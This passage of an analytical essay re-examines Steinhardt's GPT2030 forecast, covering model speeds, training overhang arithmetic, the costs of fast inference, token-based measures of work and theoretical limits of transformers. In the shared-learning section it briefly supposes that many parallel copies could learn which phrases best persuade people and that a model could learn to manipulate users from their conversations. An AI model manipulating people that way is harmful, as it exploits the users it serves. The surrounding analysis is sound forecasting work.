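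Leading models have already passed the 2030 median. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, lists a speed of 62.2 tokens a second on its page for the model, *Claude Fable 5.1*. It measured 45 to 47 tokens a second for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Two other 2026 models appear in *Claude Debuts Another Opus* and *DeepSeek V4 Pro gets refreshed*.

| Model | Tokens a second | Multiple of human thinking speed |
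|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, April 2023 | 8 | 1.0 |
| GPT2030, median forecast | 42 | 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 45 to 47 | 5.4 to 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 52.8 | 6.3 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.2 | 7.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.1 | 9.4 |

A prediction about speed also needs a measurement date, because providers' speeds change after release. One version of GPT-4 from November 2023 generated about 3,000 tokens a minute at first and about 1,200 later.

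Growth in model size could still make models slower. Epoch AI estimates that speed falls roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model with 9 trillion parameters, which the Chinchilla law implies for GPT2030, would therefore run at about one-seventh the speed of a GPT-3-sized model on the same chips. Developers can avoid much of this slowdown by using only some of a model's parameters for each token. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, uses 49 billion of its 1.6 trillion.

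### The training overhang

A developer needs many chips to train a model and still has them when training ends. Steinhardt used this to estimate how many copies of the model the developer could run. The training overhang is the amount of work a model could do if its owner used as much compute to run it as it took to train it.

GPT-3 took 3.1 × 10²³ FLOP to train and needs 3.5 × 10¹¹ FLOP to produce a token:

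3.1 × 10²³ / 3.5 × 10¹¹ ≈ 9 × 10¹¹ tokens

A person thinking at 500 tokens a minute, day and night, would get through 263 million tokens in a year. At that rate, GPT-3's overhang is equivalent to about 3,400 years of human thought.

The calculation has a simpler form. Training takes about 6 operations per parameter for each training token, and running the model takes about 2 per parameter for each token it writes. With N parameters and D training tokens,

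overhang = 6ND / 2N = 3D

The size of the model cancels out, so the compute used for training could generate about three times as many tokens as the model was trained on. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens, which gives 900 billion. Each further trillion training tokens adds about 11,400 human-equivalent years, so a training set of 15 trillion tokens gives about 170,000. Forecasting the overhang therefore means forecasting the amount of training data. If developers run short of text, the overhang would be smaller, because the same training compute would go into a larger model that takes more compute to run.

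Steinhardt scaled GPT-3's overhang up to a training run of 10²⁸ FLOP in three steps.

| Step | Factor | Human-equivalent years |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 as OpenAI trained it | | 3,400 |
| The same compute spent on a smaller model and more text | × 4 | 13,600 |
| Growth to 10²⁸ FLOP under the Chinchilla law | × 180 | 2.4 million |
| Growth after allowing for limited data | × 100 instead of × 180 | 1.4 million |
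| Figure in the post | | 1.8 million |

For the last adjustment, Steinhardt considered two extremes. If developers could use only high-quality text, the overhang would grow 8-fold. If they generated extra text with models, it could grow 300-fold, because generating the text uses training compute without making the finished model larger. He guessed that the actual growth would be between 12-fold and 200-fold, with a central estimate of 100-fold.

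But 3,400 × 4 × 100 is about 1.4 million, and reaching the median of 1.8 million takes 132-fold growth. The low end of the range has a similar problem. Growth of 12-fold would give about 160,000 years, yet the published range starts at 400,000, even though Steinhardt meant to widen it. The error in the median hardly matters when the top of the range is 25 times the bottom, but the error at the low end matters more because it excludes some of the outcomes in which data runs short.

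Converting years of work into a number of copies also requires assuming how long the training run takes. Steinhardt wrote that 1.8 million copies at 5 times human speed could finish the work in 2.4 months. That holds only if the developer's chips could repeat the training run in 2.4 months. In his estimate of shared learning, he allowed for a run of up to 1.2 years. Chips that take 1.2 years to repeat the run can run only 300,000 copies at that speed, and those copies would take 1.2 years to finish the work. The shorter run now looks more realistic, given signs in 2025 that the largest runs had settled at about two months.

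### Paying for speed

GPT2030's faster mode runs at 125 times human speed for five times the cost. Steinhardt had derived the rule behind these figures in 2022, in *How fast can we perform a forward pass?*

Running a transformer mostly means multiplying large grids of numbers, called matrices. The operator can split each matrix into square blocks, give each block to a different chip, and have the chips process many requests together as a batch. Dividing both the side length of the blocks and the batch size by k cuts each chip's arithmetic per step by a factor of k³. But each chip spends more of its time fetching numbers from memory, so its efficiency falls by a factor of k. Each step therefore runs k² times faster, and each token costs k times as much. With k = 5, the model runs 25 times faster at five times the cost per token.

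From this Steinhardt concluded that GPT2030's owner could have 360,000 agents each do a year of work in three days. His own rule doesn't allow it. At normal speed, 1.8 million copies working at 5 times human speed produce 9 million human-equivalent years of work per year. In the fast mode their chips produce a fifth of that, or 1.8 million. Since each fast copy works at 125 times human speed, the number of copies is

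1,800,000 / 125 = 14,400

Each copy finishes a year of work in about three days, so the owner gets 14,400 agent-years in that time. Getting 360,000 agent-years would take 2.4 months. Steinhardt had divided the number of copies by 5 instead of 125. A commenter on the post credits Tom Davidson, who built a model of how AI could speed up AI research, with finding the error, and notes that the original figure would mean getting compute for free.

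Some of the conclusions still hold after the correction. Steinhardt had argued that GPT2030 could produce ten times the annual output of US mathematicians every few days, and he put the number of those mathematicians at 3,000. A human-equivalent year counts every hour of the day and night, so 14,400 of them equal about 63,000 working years of 2,000 hours each. That is still 21 times what 3,000 people work in a year.

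The rule overestimates speed on real hardware. Chips have to exchange results after each step, and every exchange involves a fixed delay, however little data they send. Steinhardt put the delays at one or two microseconds and left them out of the rule. Epoch AI gives about 30 microseconds for a common type of exchange between eight chips in one machine. DeepMind's Chinchilla model needs 160 multiplications in a row for each token. If each of these had to wait 30 microseconds, the delays alone would limit the model to about 210 tokens a second, compared with the 1,400 implied by Steinhardt's estimate for the entire calculation.

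*Ultra-High Interactivity on NVIDIA GPUs?* (Shan, Nishball and Quilici, 2026) reports measurements from August 2026 of a setup in which raising the speed for each user from 25 to 260 tokens a second cut each chip's total output from 5,900 tokens a second to 200. Output fell roughly 30-fold for a tenfold gain in speed, whereas the rule predicts a threefold loss. Specialised software called TileRT reached 494 tokens a second on eight Nvidia chips, or 59 times human thinking speed, but could serve only one request at a time.

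GPT2030's fast mode, at 125 times human speed, would need about 1,040 tokens a second. That seems achievable by 2030, because chips built for speed, such as those from Cerebras, can already run some models faster than any eight-GPU machine could. Ordinary AI chips seem unlikely to reach that speed at only five times the normal cost.

Customers can already buy some extra speed. Anthropic sells a mode of Claude Fable 5.2 that is up to 2.5 times faster for twice the normal price. The fast mode of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, cost six times the standard price in February 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison. The premium has fallen, but prices include a profit margin, so they are only a rough guide to what speed costs the developer.

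### Shared learning

To share what it learns, each copy of a model computes a small adjustment to the weights from its own experience. A central server averages these adjustments and sends the result back to every copy. Training already works this way across thousands of chips, and averaging over a very large batch loses little as long as the examples still add new information.

Steinhardt estimated that a million copies could learn in parallel at human speed. Together they would do a million days of learning each day, which is 2,740 years, and he rounded this down to 2,500. He reached the million in two ways. First, he divided the overhang of 1.8 million years by a training run of at most 1.2 years, which gives at least 1.5 million copies. The corrected overhang still gives more than a million. Second, he started from ChatGPT's 13 million daily users in January 2023. At a few minutes of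 text each, they received about 50,000 person-days of text a day, so a service 20 times as large would reach a million.

If the training run lasted 2.4 months, as his other calculation assumes, the same chips could run 9 million copies and the estimate would rise to nearly 25,000 years a day. The doubtful part of the argument is whether the copies' experience amounts to years of learning, not how many copies could run.

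One reader objected that a person who studies for years looks for gaps in their knowledge, follows a question for months and tries to connect ideas, while a model that answers users does none of this. Users choose the questions, the reader argued, and mostly ask about things they expect the model to do well, so it gets the least practice where it is weakest. The objection seems right for chatbots.

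Parallel learning is also limited in depth, because when a million copies learn for one day, no copy has more than a day of experience to build on. They could cover a million separate topics, or find out which of a million phrases persuades people best. But they couldn't get through a subject in which each lesson requires the previous one, unless they updated the weights many times during the day. Even then, a project that needs feedback from a customer after six months would take six months.

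The objection is weaker for training on problems with checkable answers, where the model tries many approaches and learns from those that work. DeepSeek reportedly generated trillions of tokens this way while training its R1 model, and each trillion is about 3,800 human-equivalent years. This is real exploration on a scale similar to Steinhardt's estimate, but it happens before release and mostly in subjects such as mathematics and programming. For a model to quickly learn to manipulate people from its conversations, a developer would have to keep updating the weights from those conversations and have a reliable signal of which attempts had worked.

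### What a human-equivalent year measures

The unit counts words, which are a poor measure of work. Denain, Ho and Sevilla (2025) tested this in *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* by converting OpenAI's output into workers in two ways. One used their estimate that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 500 tokens a minute produces 240,000 in an eight-hour day, so by that measure OpenAI had about 80 million digital workers.

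Denain and colleagues then looked at software tasks from METR, the organisation that measures time horizons. GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million for a working day. At that rate, the same output corresponds to only 2.4 to 24 million workers. Combining the two methods, they got a median estimate of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Another common method, which divides computing power by an estimate of what the human brain uses, gives about 100,000 workers.

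Steinhardt equates an hour of human thought with 30,000 tokens. GPT-5 therefore needed 3 to 33 times as many tokens as his conversion assumes, and at that rate the 1.8 million years fall to between 54,000 and 540,000 years. The conversion can also overestimate the tokens needed. For example, GPT-5 translates text with far fewer tokens than the conversion assumes.

Writing speed is misleading for the same reason. At Fable 5.1's 62 tokens a second, writing 100,000 tokens in sequence would take 27 minutes, and writing a million would take four and a half hours. A model this fast could produce words at over seven times human thinking speed and still take longer than a person to do the job.

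The number of tokens per result also depends on how much effort the customer sets the model to put into a task. On a set of tests run by Artificial Analysis (2026), Claude Fable 5.1 wrote 13.1 million tokens at its lowest effort setting and 143.7 million at its highest, or 18 and 200 days of work in human-equivalent time. Measured by tokens, the model did 11 times as much work at the highest setting, while its score rose from 58 to 66.

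Producing those tokens also uses chips less efficiently than training does. During training, or when a model reads a prompt, a chip processes many tokens at once. When the model writes, the chip produces one token at a time for each user and has to fetch the weights and a stored record of the conversation for every token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) shows that fetching this data usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Denain and colleagues assumed that chips use only 5% to 30% of their arithmetic capacity when running models. If a developer uses 40% of that capacity in training and 10% when running the model, the real overhang is a quarter of 3D.

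Long prompts make this much worse, and the overhang formula ignores prompt length. Epoch AI estimated how many tokens Kimi K2.6, a large open Chinese model, could write if it ran on all of Nvidia's latest chips sold by the end of 2025. With prompts of 8,000 tokens, it could write 20 billion tokens a second, equivalent to 2.4 billion people thinking without a break. With prompts of 128,000 tokens, which are realistic for long programming sessions, it could write 500 million a second, equivalent to 60 million people.

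Finally, a million years of work is useful only if it can be divided among the copies. Suppose a project would take one person a year, and a tenth of it has to happen in sequence. A model at 5 times human speed needs at least 7 days for that tenth, however many copies work on the rest. If the sequential part is an experiment that takes 36 days in a laboratory, faster thinking doesn't shorten it. Large numbers of copies will therefore make the biggest difference to work that splits into independent pieces, such as searching a million files for security flaws.

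### What the work costs

Claude Fable 5.2 costs $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic, so a human-equivalent year of its output costs about $10,500. The full 1.8 million years would cost $19 billion at that price. DeepSeek V4 Pro costs $3.96 per million output tokens, or about $1,000 per human-equivalent year.

These figures exclude input tokens. Epoch AI treats 25 input tokens per output token as typical of coding agents, and in one estimate assumes that 80% of the input is repeated text billed at a reduced price. At Fable 5.2's prices, the input then costs slightly more than the output, and the total for a year is about $22,000.

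Prices per token have fallen considerably since 2023. GPT-4o, for example, cost between a sixth and a quarter of GPT-4's launch price. Recent prices for frontier models have moved in both directions. Anthropic cut its output price from $50 to $40 between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2, while OpenAI charges $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra, 2.5 times its predecessor's price.

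The cost of a finished task can rise even when token prices fall. Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5.1 cost 20% more per task than Fable 5 at the highest setting because it generated about 1.7 times as many tokens. No token price had risen, and repeated input had become 75% cheaper. Artificial Analysis (2026) also reports that GPT-6 Astra matched Fable 5.1's score at about 40% of the cost per task, although the two models had the same list prices for input and output.

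Comparing models at the same level of ability shows a much faster decline in price. In the November 2026 results in Artificial Analysis' *Anthropic*, Fable 5.2 at its lowest setting scored 54 and cost $3.10 per task. Fable 5.1, released in September, scored 49 at its highest setting and cost $12.99. Customers could get a better result for about a quarter of the price and in a quarter of the time. Those who wanted the best available result paid more than before, since Fable 5.2's highest setting scored 65 and cost $26.54 per task. Forecasters who predict that "AI will be ten times cheaper by 2030" have to specify whether they mean a fixed level of ability or the best model of the day, because the price of the first has been falling while the price of the second has been rising.

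Denain and colleagues calculated that GPT-5 could do programming that takes a person an hour for $1 to $10, while a programmer might earn $50 to $100 for it. The same number of tokens would cost $4 to $40 from Fable 5.2. Newer models probably need fewer tokens for the same task, but for hard work at high effort, the cost advantage over a person may be smaller than one would expect from the price of a token.

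### Token volumes and agents

Companies already run models on a scale that sounds like GPT2030. According to Epoch AI, Google was processing 1.2 billion tokens a second by May 2026. Most of these were probably input, and Epoch AI's rough conversion gives 130 million output tokens a second. That is as many words as 16 million people would produce by thinking nonstop. Much of this output consists of short summaries above search results, so it isn't equivalent to the work of 16 million researchers.

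Use inside companies shows a similar pattern. Meta's 85,000 employees used 60 trillion tokens in one month. Epoch AI estimates that this included about a million output tokens per employee per day, which in Steinhardt's unit is equivalent to four full-time colleagues for each employee. The investor Tunguz, writing about figures from OpenAI, describes a 40-fold increase in compute spending that brought three times as many hours of work. People had to intervene in over half of the successful tasks that lasted four to eight hours.

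Single projects use far fewer copies than the overhang would allow. Anthropic found in its own testing that Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate hundreds of subagents, sometimes more than a thousand. A subagent is a copy that a leading copy assigns to part of the job. Cost is one reason projects don't use more. If a thousand subagents each wrote 50 tokens a second for a day, the output alone would cost about $173,000 at Fable 5.2's standard price.

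A model's owner has to turn away some customers to run a million copies for itself. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run a model of fixed size is growing 3.4-fold a year, while the number of tokens people use has been growing about 10-fold. Over five years, the first rate gives 450-fold growth and the second 100,000-fold, so they can't both continue unless models come to need far less compute per token. Epoch AI expects large models to become more expensive and everyday users to move to smaller ones, which are improving quickly. The overhang would then describe what an owner could do in an emergency, or for a project it valued more than the lost sales.

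For a checkable forecast, it is better to predict the time and cost of an accepted result. At GPT-5's token use and the speed and price of late 2026, an eight-hour software task would take between 4 and 36 hours of continuous writing and cost between $32 and $320. A forecaster who expects large gains by 2030 could write:

> By 31 December 2030, an AI system on public sale will complete at least 80% of 200 unpublished software tasks that each took a skilled professional about eight hours. It will start all 200 tasks at the same moment, finish all work within one hour, and cost less than $20 a task on average.

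The claim covers writing speed, tokens per result, parallel copies and price in a single test. Developers can improve whichever of these is easiest, and the claim doesn't depend on how fast people think.

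## The objection from the limits of transformers

Speed and parallel copies matter only if a model can do the task at all. In June 2023 an AI researcher who posts as xuan replied on Twitter to Steinhardt's projection. She accepted that models would run faster, and noted that developers were already running copies in parallel and training on several kinds of data, but wrote, "I just don't buy the superhuman capabilities." She thought training on images or other data would let people automate more tasks, but saw no reason to think it would make a model much better at everything else.

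She objected mainly that the projection relied on some version of the scaling hypothesis, the view that more compute and data, applied to broadly current methods, will keep producing more capable models. She found this implausible because experiments suggested that transformers learn shortcuts instead of general algorithms. Long multiplication is a general algorithm because it works on numbers of any length. A shortcut gives the right answer on problems like those in training and fails on others.

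In her view, more data would not fix this. However many examples there are, a large enough set of shortcuts can fit them as well as the general algorithm does, so fitting the examples doesn't favor the algorithm. More compute doesn't obviously help either, because a bigger model has room for more shortcuts. She allowed that limiting the model's capacity or supervising every step of its working could help, but she thought such supervision would require knowing so much of the algorithm that one might as well program it directly.

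### The experiments behind the objection

She cited three papers. *Neural Networks and the Chomsky Hierarchy* (2022) reports the largest experiment. Delétang, Ruoss and colleagues trained 20,910 small networks on 15 tasks involving strings of symbols. The Chomsky hierarchy ranks such tasks by the kind of memory a machine needs to solve them. The researchers trained each network on strings of up to 40 symbols and tested it on strings of 41 to 500. A network that had learned the general rule should do about as well on the longer strings.

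One of the easiest tasks is parity, which means deciding whether a string contains an even number of b's. Solving it requires remembering only whether the count so far is even or odd. A recurrent network, an older design that reads one symbol at a time and carries a memory forward, scored 100%. The best transformer scored 52%, compared with 50% for guessing. Transformers reached the pass mark of 90% on only two of the 15 tasks.

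The researchers could partly explain the failure on another task, in which the network follows moves around a circle of five positions. Attention computes averages, so the transformer had learned what fraction of the symbols were moves in each direction, not how many there were. One extra move changes that fraction by five percentage points in a string of 20 symbols but by only 0.2 points in a string of 500, where the network could no longer tell the possible answers apart.

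In *Faith and Fate* (2023), Dziri, Lu and colleagues tested much larger models on multiplication, logic puzzles and a problem about choosing numbers from a list. GPT-4 multiplied two three-digit numbers correctly 59% of the time. The researchers then trained GPT-3 on about 1.8 million multiplication problems. It became almost perfect on problems of the sizes it had trained on but did badly on larger ones. Training it on worked solutions didn't help with the larger problems, and neither did continuing to train it long after it had mastered the training sizes. The extended training without worked solutions cost $50,000.

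The worked solutions also contained signs of shortcuts. The model had not trained on four-digit by two-digit products, and 82.3% of its correct answers to them followed working with at least one mistake. Models also tended to get the first and last digits right when the answer as a whole was wrong. The last digit of a product depends only on the last digits of the two numbers, so a model can learn to predict it without learning to multiply.

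The third experiment shows a single shortcut most clearly. In *Can Transformers Learn to Solve Problems Recursively?*, Zhang, Tigges and colleagues (2023) trained tiny transformers to add one to a binary number. The correct method turns the run of 1s at the end of the number into 0s and the 0 before them into a 1, so 1011 becomes 1100. The model learned to find where the digits start to change, copy everything before that point, write a 1, and fill the rest with 0s. That works unless the number is all 1s, because then there is no 0 to change. The answer to 1111 + 1 is 10000, but the model tended to stop one zero short. Once the researchers had worked out the shortcut, they could predict 91% of the model's failures.

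These results are good evidence that transformers can learn shortcuts, but weaker evidence about 2030. Two of the three papers used very small models trained from scratch, and Zhang and colleagues left large models to later work. Dziri and colleagues wrote that their budget and limited access to GPT-4 had kept them from testing the limits of further training. And xuan slightly overstated the first result when she wrote that transformers seemed unable to learn the harder tasks even when they could feed each output symbol back in as input. In that setup, Delétang and colleagues found that a transformer scored 100% at writing a string out twice, a task in one of the harder classes, although it still failed to reverse a string.

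### What one pass can compute

The experiments reflect a real mathematical limit. To produce a token, a transformer passes its input through a fixed number of layers. Each layer handles all positions at once but can use only the results of earlier layers. A model with 100 layers can therefore do roughly 100 rounds of computation in which each round depends on the one before, whether the input has ten tokens or ten thousand. *Why I think strong general AI is coming soon*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives this as part of the reason GPT-3 could not divide large numbers in one shot. Long division takes more steps for longer numbers, but a single pass cannot add steps.

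A transformer can sometimes get around the limit by using a different method. For example, parity is the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd or even number of b's. Reading 1,000 symbols one at a time while remembering "even" or "odd" takes 1,000 dependent steps. Combining neighbouring symbols in pairs, then pairs of pairs, takes only ten, although the number of steps still grows with the length of the string. Counting all the b's at once and checking whether the total is odd takes the same few layers for any length, but a network that counts by averaging has to distinguish 500 in 1,000 from 501 in 1,000, a difference of 0.001.

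Transformers can compute parity in principle. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) states that they cannot at any scale, citing a 2020 proof by Michael Hahn. But that proof concerns a simplified kind of attention, and extends to the ordinary kind only under further assumptions. *Simulating Weighted Automata over Sequences and Trees with Transformers* (2024) notes that other researchers have since designed a transformer that computes parity. Dziri and colleagues point out that all their tasks, including multiplication, also belong to a class that transformers can express, so GPT-3's failures on them were failures of learning.

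Other problems do seem to need more dependent steps as the input grows. Theorists study them by treating one pass through a transformer as a fixed-depth circuit of simple logic gates. In *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey of this work, Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026) consider circuits a better guide than the Chomsky hierarchy, which suits machines that read symbols in order. *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) shows that fixed-depth transformers can solve exactly the problems in a class called TC⁰ if their width can grow with the input. This class includes parity and multiplication. According to *Let Me Think!* (2025), it probably does not include deciding whether a route connects two points in a network.

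Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought*, proved a similar limit for arithmetic expressions with nested brackets. A model with a fixed number of layers cannot evaluate expressions of every length in one pass unless the model's size grows faster than any polynomial in the length. The proof assumes that TC⁰ differs from the class NC¹, as nearly all theorists believe. It doesn't give the length at which failure begins, which for a model with 100 layers could be longer than any expression people want evaluated.

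### Written steps and tools

A commenter who posts as Teortaxes told xuan that such proofs ignore how people use transformers, and linked to a post by Bohang Zhang, one of Feng's co-authors. When a model writes out its working, each token becomes part of the input for the next pass, so the first layer can use a result that took all 100 layers to compute. If the model writes 10,000 tokens, it can do up to about a million dependent rounds of computation instead of 100.

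Feng and colleagues proved that writing out intermediate steps removes the limit on arithmetic. For any maximum length chosen in advance, a transformer with five layers can evaluate bracketed expressions up to that length if it simplifies them one operation at a time and copies out the rest at each step. Longer expressions don't require a wider model.

They also tested whether models learn such a solution through training. They gave small transformers a million training examples for each of several tasks, either with the working or with only the answer. Three-layer models that wrote out their working were almost perfect on all the tasks, including systems of five equations that took about 500 tokens to solve. Models that had to answer directly, even with five layers, mostly scored below 60%.

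The number of steps a transformer writes out also matters. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses what an idealised transformer can do with different numbers of steps.

| Written steps for an input of n tokens | What the model can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| In proportion to log n | At most slightly more |
| In proportion to n | Also every task that needs only a fixed number of memory states |
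| Any polynomial in n | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

The last row means that, in principle, a transformer with enough room to write can run any reasonably efficient algorithm, though in practice it may need too much room. Merrill and Sabharwal show that a number of steps proportional to the square of the input's length is enough to decide whether two points in a network are connected. For a 10,000-token description of the network, that could mean writing 100 million tokens, which would take Claude Fable 5.1 almost 19 days at its speed of 62 tokens a second.

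Some of this writing is unavoidable. *Lower Bounds for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Hard-Attention Transformers* (2025) proves minimum numbers of steps for several problems, although again for a simplified kind of attention. *Let Me Think!* describes problems on which it takes exponentially many short chains of thought to match one long one. On such problems, GPT2030's million copies would add little, and its speed would matter much more.

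Tools are usually the better way around this limit. A model that can run programs can write a short one that traces a network in a fraction of a second, instead of tracing it token by token itself. Steinhardt had expected improvements of this sort, and listed better chains of thought, fewer arithmetic errors and the translation of mathematics into computer-checkable form among the easy gains still available. So he did assume, as xuan said, that progress would continue, but he didn't assume that models would answer in a single pass.

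Asa Cooper Stickland also replied that researchers had seven years to find something better than transformers. She agreed, but said that forecasters who rely on new designs should say so, which is fair. So far the field hasn't needed a new design. According to Kolaitis and Sengupta, essentially all large language models still use transformers.

### Expressing an algorithm and learning it

None of these proofs fully answers xuan's objection. She knew that some versions of the transformer can in theory run any program, and she distinguished what transformers can express from what they learn. A proof that suitable weights exist doesn't show that training will find them. GPT-3, for example, failed on larger multiplications even after training on worked solutions.

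Yet Feng's models did learn from worked solutions. One difference is how much longer the test problems were than those in training. Feng and colleagues trained a model on expressions with up to 15 operations and found that it still did well with 16 to 18, which is at most 20% more. Delétang's longest test strings were more than 12 times as long as any in training. Feng's result shows that a model can learn more than a list of answers, but it doesn't show that the model has learned a rule that works at every length. Feng and colleagues left the theory of generalisation to future work.

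The range of problem sizes in training probably matters too. Delétang and colleagues trained a recurrent network with an added memory to reverse strings. When the training strings had fewer than 10 symbols, the network failed on longer ones, but with a wider range of lengths it learned the general method. Dziri's worked solutions went no larger than three digits by two, which may have been too narrow a range for the model to learn a general method. Dziri tested a different kind of network from Delétang's, so this is only a plausible explanation.

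The size of the steps also matters. Zhang's tiny models completely failed at one way of listing the contents of a branching tree, but did well at a single step of the procedure. *Transformer-Based Models Are Not Yet Perfect At Learning to Emulate Structural Recursion* (2024) reports follow-up experiments in which even one-layer models performed single steps of the binary task with perfect accuracy. A model that learns small steps reliably and writes down each result can complete a procedure that it would never learn to do in one go.

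*Transformers Provably Learn Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Length Generalization* (2025) proves that, for certain artificial problems, training finds a step-by-step method that works on inputs longer than those in the training data. This disproves the general claim that transformers can learn only shortcuts. The proof doesn't establish how often they learn such methods from the messy mixture of problems in an actual training run.

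Her two exceptions leave out training on problems with checkable answers, which is the biggest practical change since 2023. With this method, nobody has to supply the algorithm or supervise each step. It can reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, so it doesn't rule out shortcuts. But a shortcut that works on one kind of problem will usually fail on many others, and a general method may be easier to learn if the problems are varied enough. For example, a model would have to store 8.1 billion answers to memorise every product of two five-digit numbers, while the rule for multiplying them fits on a page.

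### Do errors add up?

Writing more steps also creates more chances to make a mistake. As in the earlier example of a 50-step task, the chance of finishing without a mistake is pⁿ, where p is the accuracy per step and n is the number of steps. Dziri and colleagues used a version of this argument to conclude that a transformer's chance of failing such tasks approaches 100% exponentially fast as the tasks get longer.

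| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with even odds | Chance of completing 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 693 | 37% |
| 99.99% | 6,931 | 90% |

The arithmetic is correct, and early models behaved this way. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* cites tests of Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model, in which each extra operation in a chain cut the success rate by a factor of two or three. At a factor of 2.5, five more operations would cut the success rate to about 1% of its original value.

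But compounding errors don't set a fixed limit on task length. Cutting the error rate tenfold makes the longest achievable task about ten times as long. If developers keep halving the error rate, that length keeps doubling, which is one way to understand METR's time horizons. Compounding errors explain why long tasks are hard at a given date, but they don't determine how long a task models will be able to complete in 2030.

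It also matters whether the model can recover. Dziri's own formula allows for this. Let ε be the chance of going wrong at each step, and c the chance that a model which has gone wrong gets back on track at the next. Over a long task, the chance of being right settles at

c / (c + ε)

If ε is 1% and c is 0.01%, the formula gives 1%. Dziri and colleagues assumed that c was very small because their models could recover only by luck. A model that rereads its work or runs tests can do much better. If it repairs a mistake one time in five (c is 20%) and ε is still 1%, the formula gives 95%, however long the task.

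Repeating each step also reduces errors. If three copies of a model do each step independently, each with 99% accuracy, and the majority answer is used, that answer is wrong about 0.03% of the time. The number of steps that can be completed with a 50% chance of no errors then rises from 69 to about 2,300. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so the real gain is often smaller.

A developer can use more of this when mistakes are easy to notice. The model gets a clear signal when a program crashes or a proof checker rejects a proof, but not when a research plan contains a bad assumption. That may be why GPT-6 Astra never caught its mistake with the answer limit in Epoch AI's test.

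### The Illusion of Thinking

In June 2025 Apple researchers revived the objection for reasoning models. In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues tested such models on four puzzles whose difficulty they could raise in small steps. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of n disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so seven disks take 127 and ten take 1,023.

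On easy puzzles, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better. Reasoning models did better on harder puzzles, but both kinds failed completely on puzzles beyond a certain size. Near that point the reasoning models began to write less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for the Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Their performance also varied strangely between puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet could make about 100 correct moves in the Tower of Hanoi but no more than five in a puzzle about ferrying people across a river, which suggests that it had seen the Tower of Hanoi much more often in training.

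The best-known reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, began as a joke that Alex Lawsen wrote with Anthropic's Claude Opus. Parts of its mathematics are wrong, but it made two good points. The Apple researchers had marked models as failing some river-crossing puzzles that had no solution. Models could also write a program that prints the moves for a 15-disk Tower of Hanoi when Lawsen asked for one.

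Lawsen also argued that the models had run out of tokens, but that explains only part of the result. The Apple researchers allowed 64,000 tokens. At about ten tokens a move, a Tower of Hanoi with ten disks needs roughly 10,000, and the puzzle exceeds the limit only at 13 disks. Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the tests in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025). When they used only solvable river puzzles, the models solved some with more than 100 pairs of people. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models still began to fail at about eight disks, even when the researchers let them work in stages.

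A steady error rate could account for much of the apparent collapse, because each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A model that gets each move right 99.9% of the time would solve 88% of seven-disk puzzles, 36% of ten-disk puzzles and 2% of twelve-disk puzzles. This doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder. That remains the most interesting finding, and it looks more like a result of training than a limit of the design.

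Later that year, Meyerson and colleagues showed how much depends on the setup. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, they had copies of a small OpenAI model solve the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. Each copy chose only one move, and the copies voted on each move. Every move was correct. This shows that errors need not accumulate, even over a million steps. But it is little evidence of whether a model could plan such a project, because the researchers had supplied the strategy and divided up the work.

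### Which limits can refute a forecast

A proof about a single pass can refute only forecasts about answers that a model gives without first writing out steps or running programs. Some of these forecasts matter, such as those about systems that have to respond in a fraction of a second. But Steinhardt's claims were about completed tasks, and a model that proves a theorem may write for hours and run programs. The same model can also perform very differently depending on the setup, as GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show.

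A limit on the whole system, including its written steps and tools, is much more serious than a limit on the transformer alone. Some problems have no algorithm, and others seem to need more computation than anybody will ever have. A forecast that AI will solve every case of such a problem is wrong whatever architecture the AI uses. But these limits also apply to people, so they cannot show that a machine will never outperform mathematicians. Limits on sequential work can also refute a forecast of how fast AI will complete a task. If a task requires writing 100 million tokens in order and no tool can shorten it, a model that writes 1,000 tokens a second will need more than a day.

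A measured failure is different, because it belongs to a particular model on a particular date. GPT-4's score of 59% on three-digit multiplication would count against a forecast for 2030 if several later generations had stayed near 59% under the same conditions. Forecasters can check this by following the scores over time, as they would for any benchmark. The critics of 2023 mostly had one or two generations to go on. Talia Ringer, a co-author of the paper on recursion, thought that GPT-4 was only a modest advance and that the field was heading "nowhere too interesting very quickly". When another commenter objected that GPT-4 was strong evidence against the supposed limits, xuan answered that her own view was fairly close to Ringer's.

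Results from 2026 contradict that reading. AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, so the tendency to learn shortcuts did not prevent superhuman results in at least one of the fields that Steinhardt named. Models still appear to rely on shortcuts, since Claude Opus 5 failed to repeat its ARC-AGI-3 success on similar puzzles. The objection is therefore still a good reason to doubt that a model with a high score will do as well on unfamiliar work. A forecaster can allow for this by testing models on new problems that are longer than the available examples.

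Someone who thinks the limit will last could also commit to it in advance:

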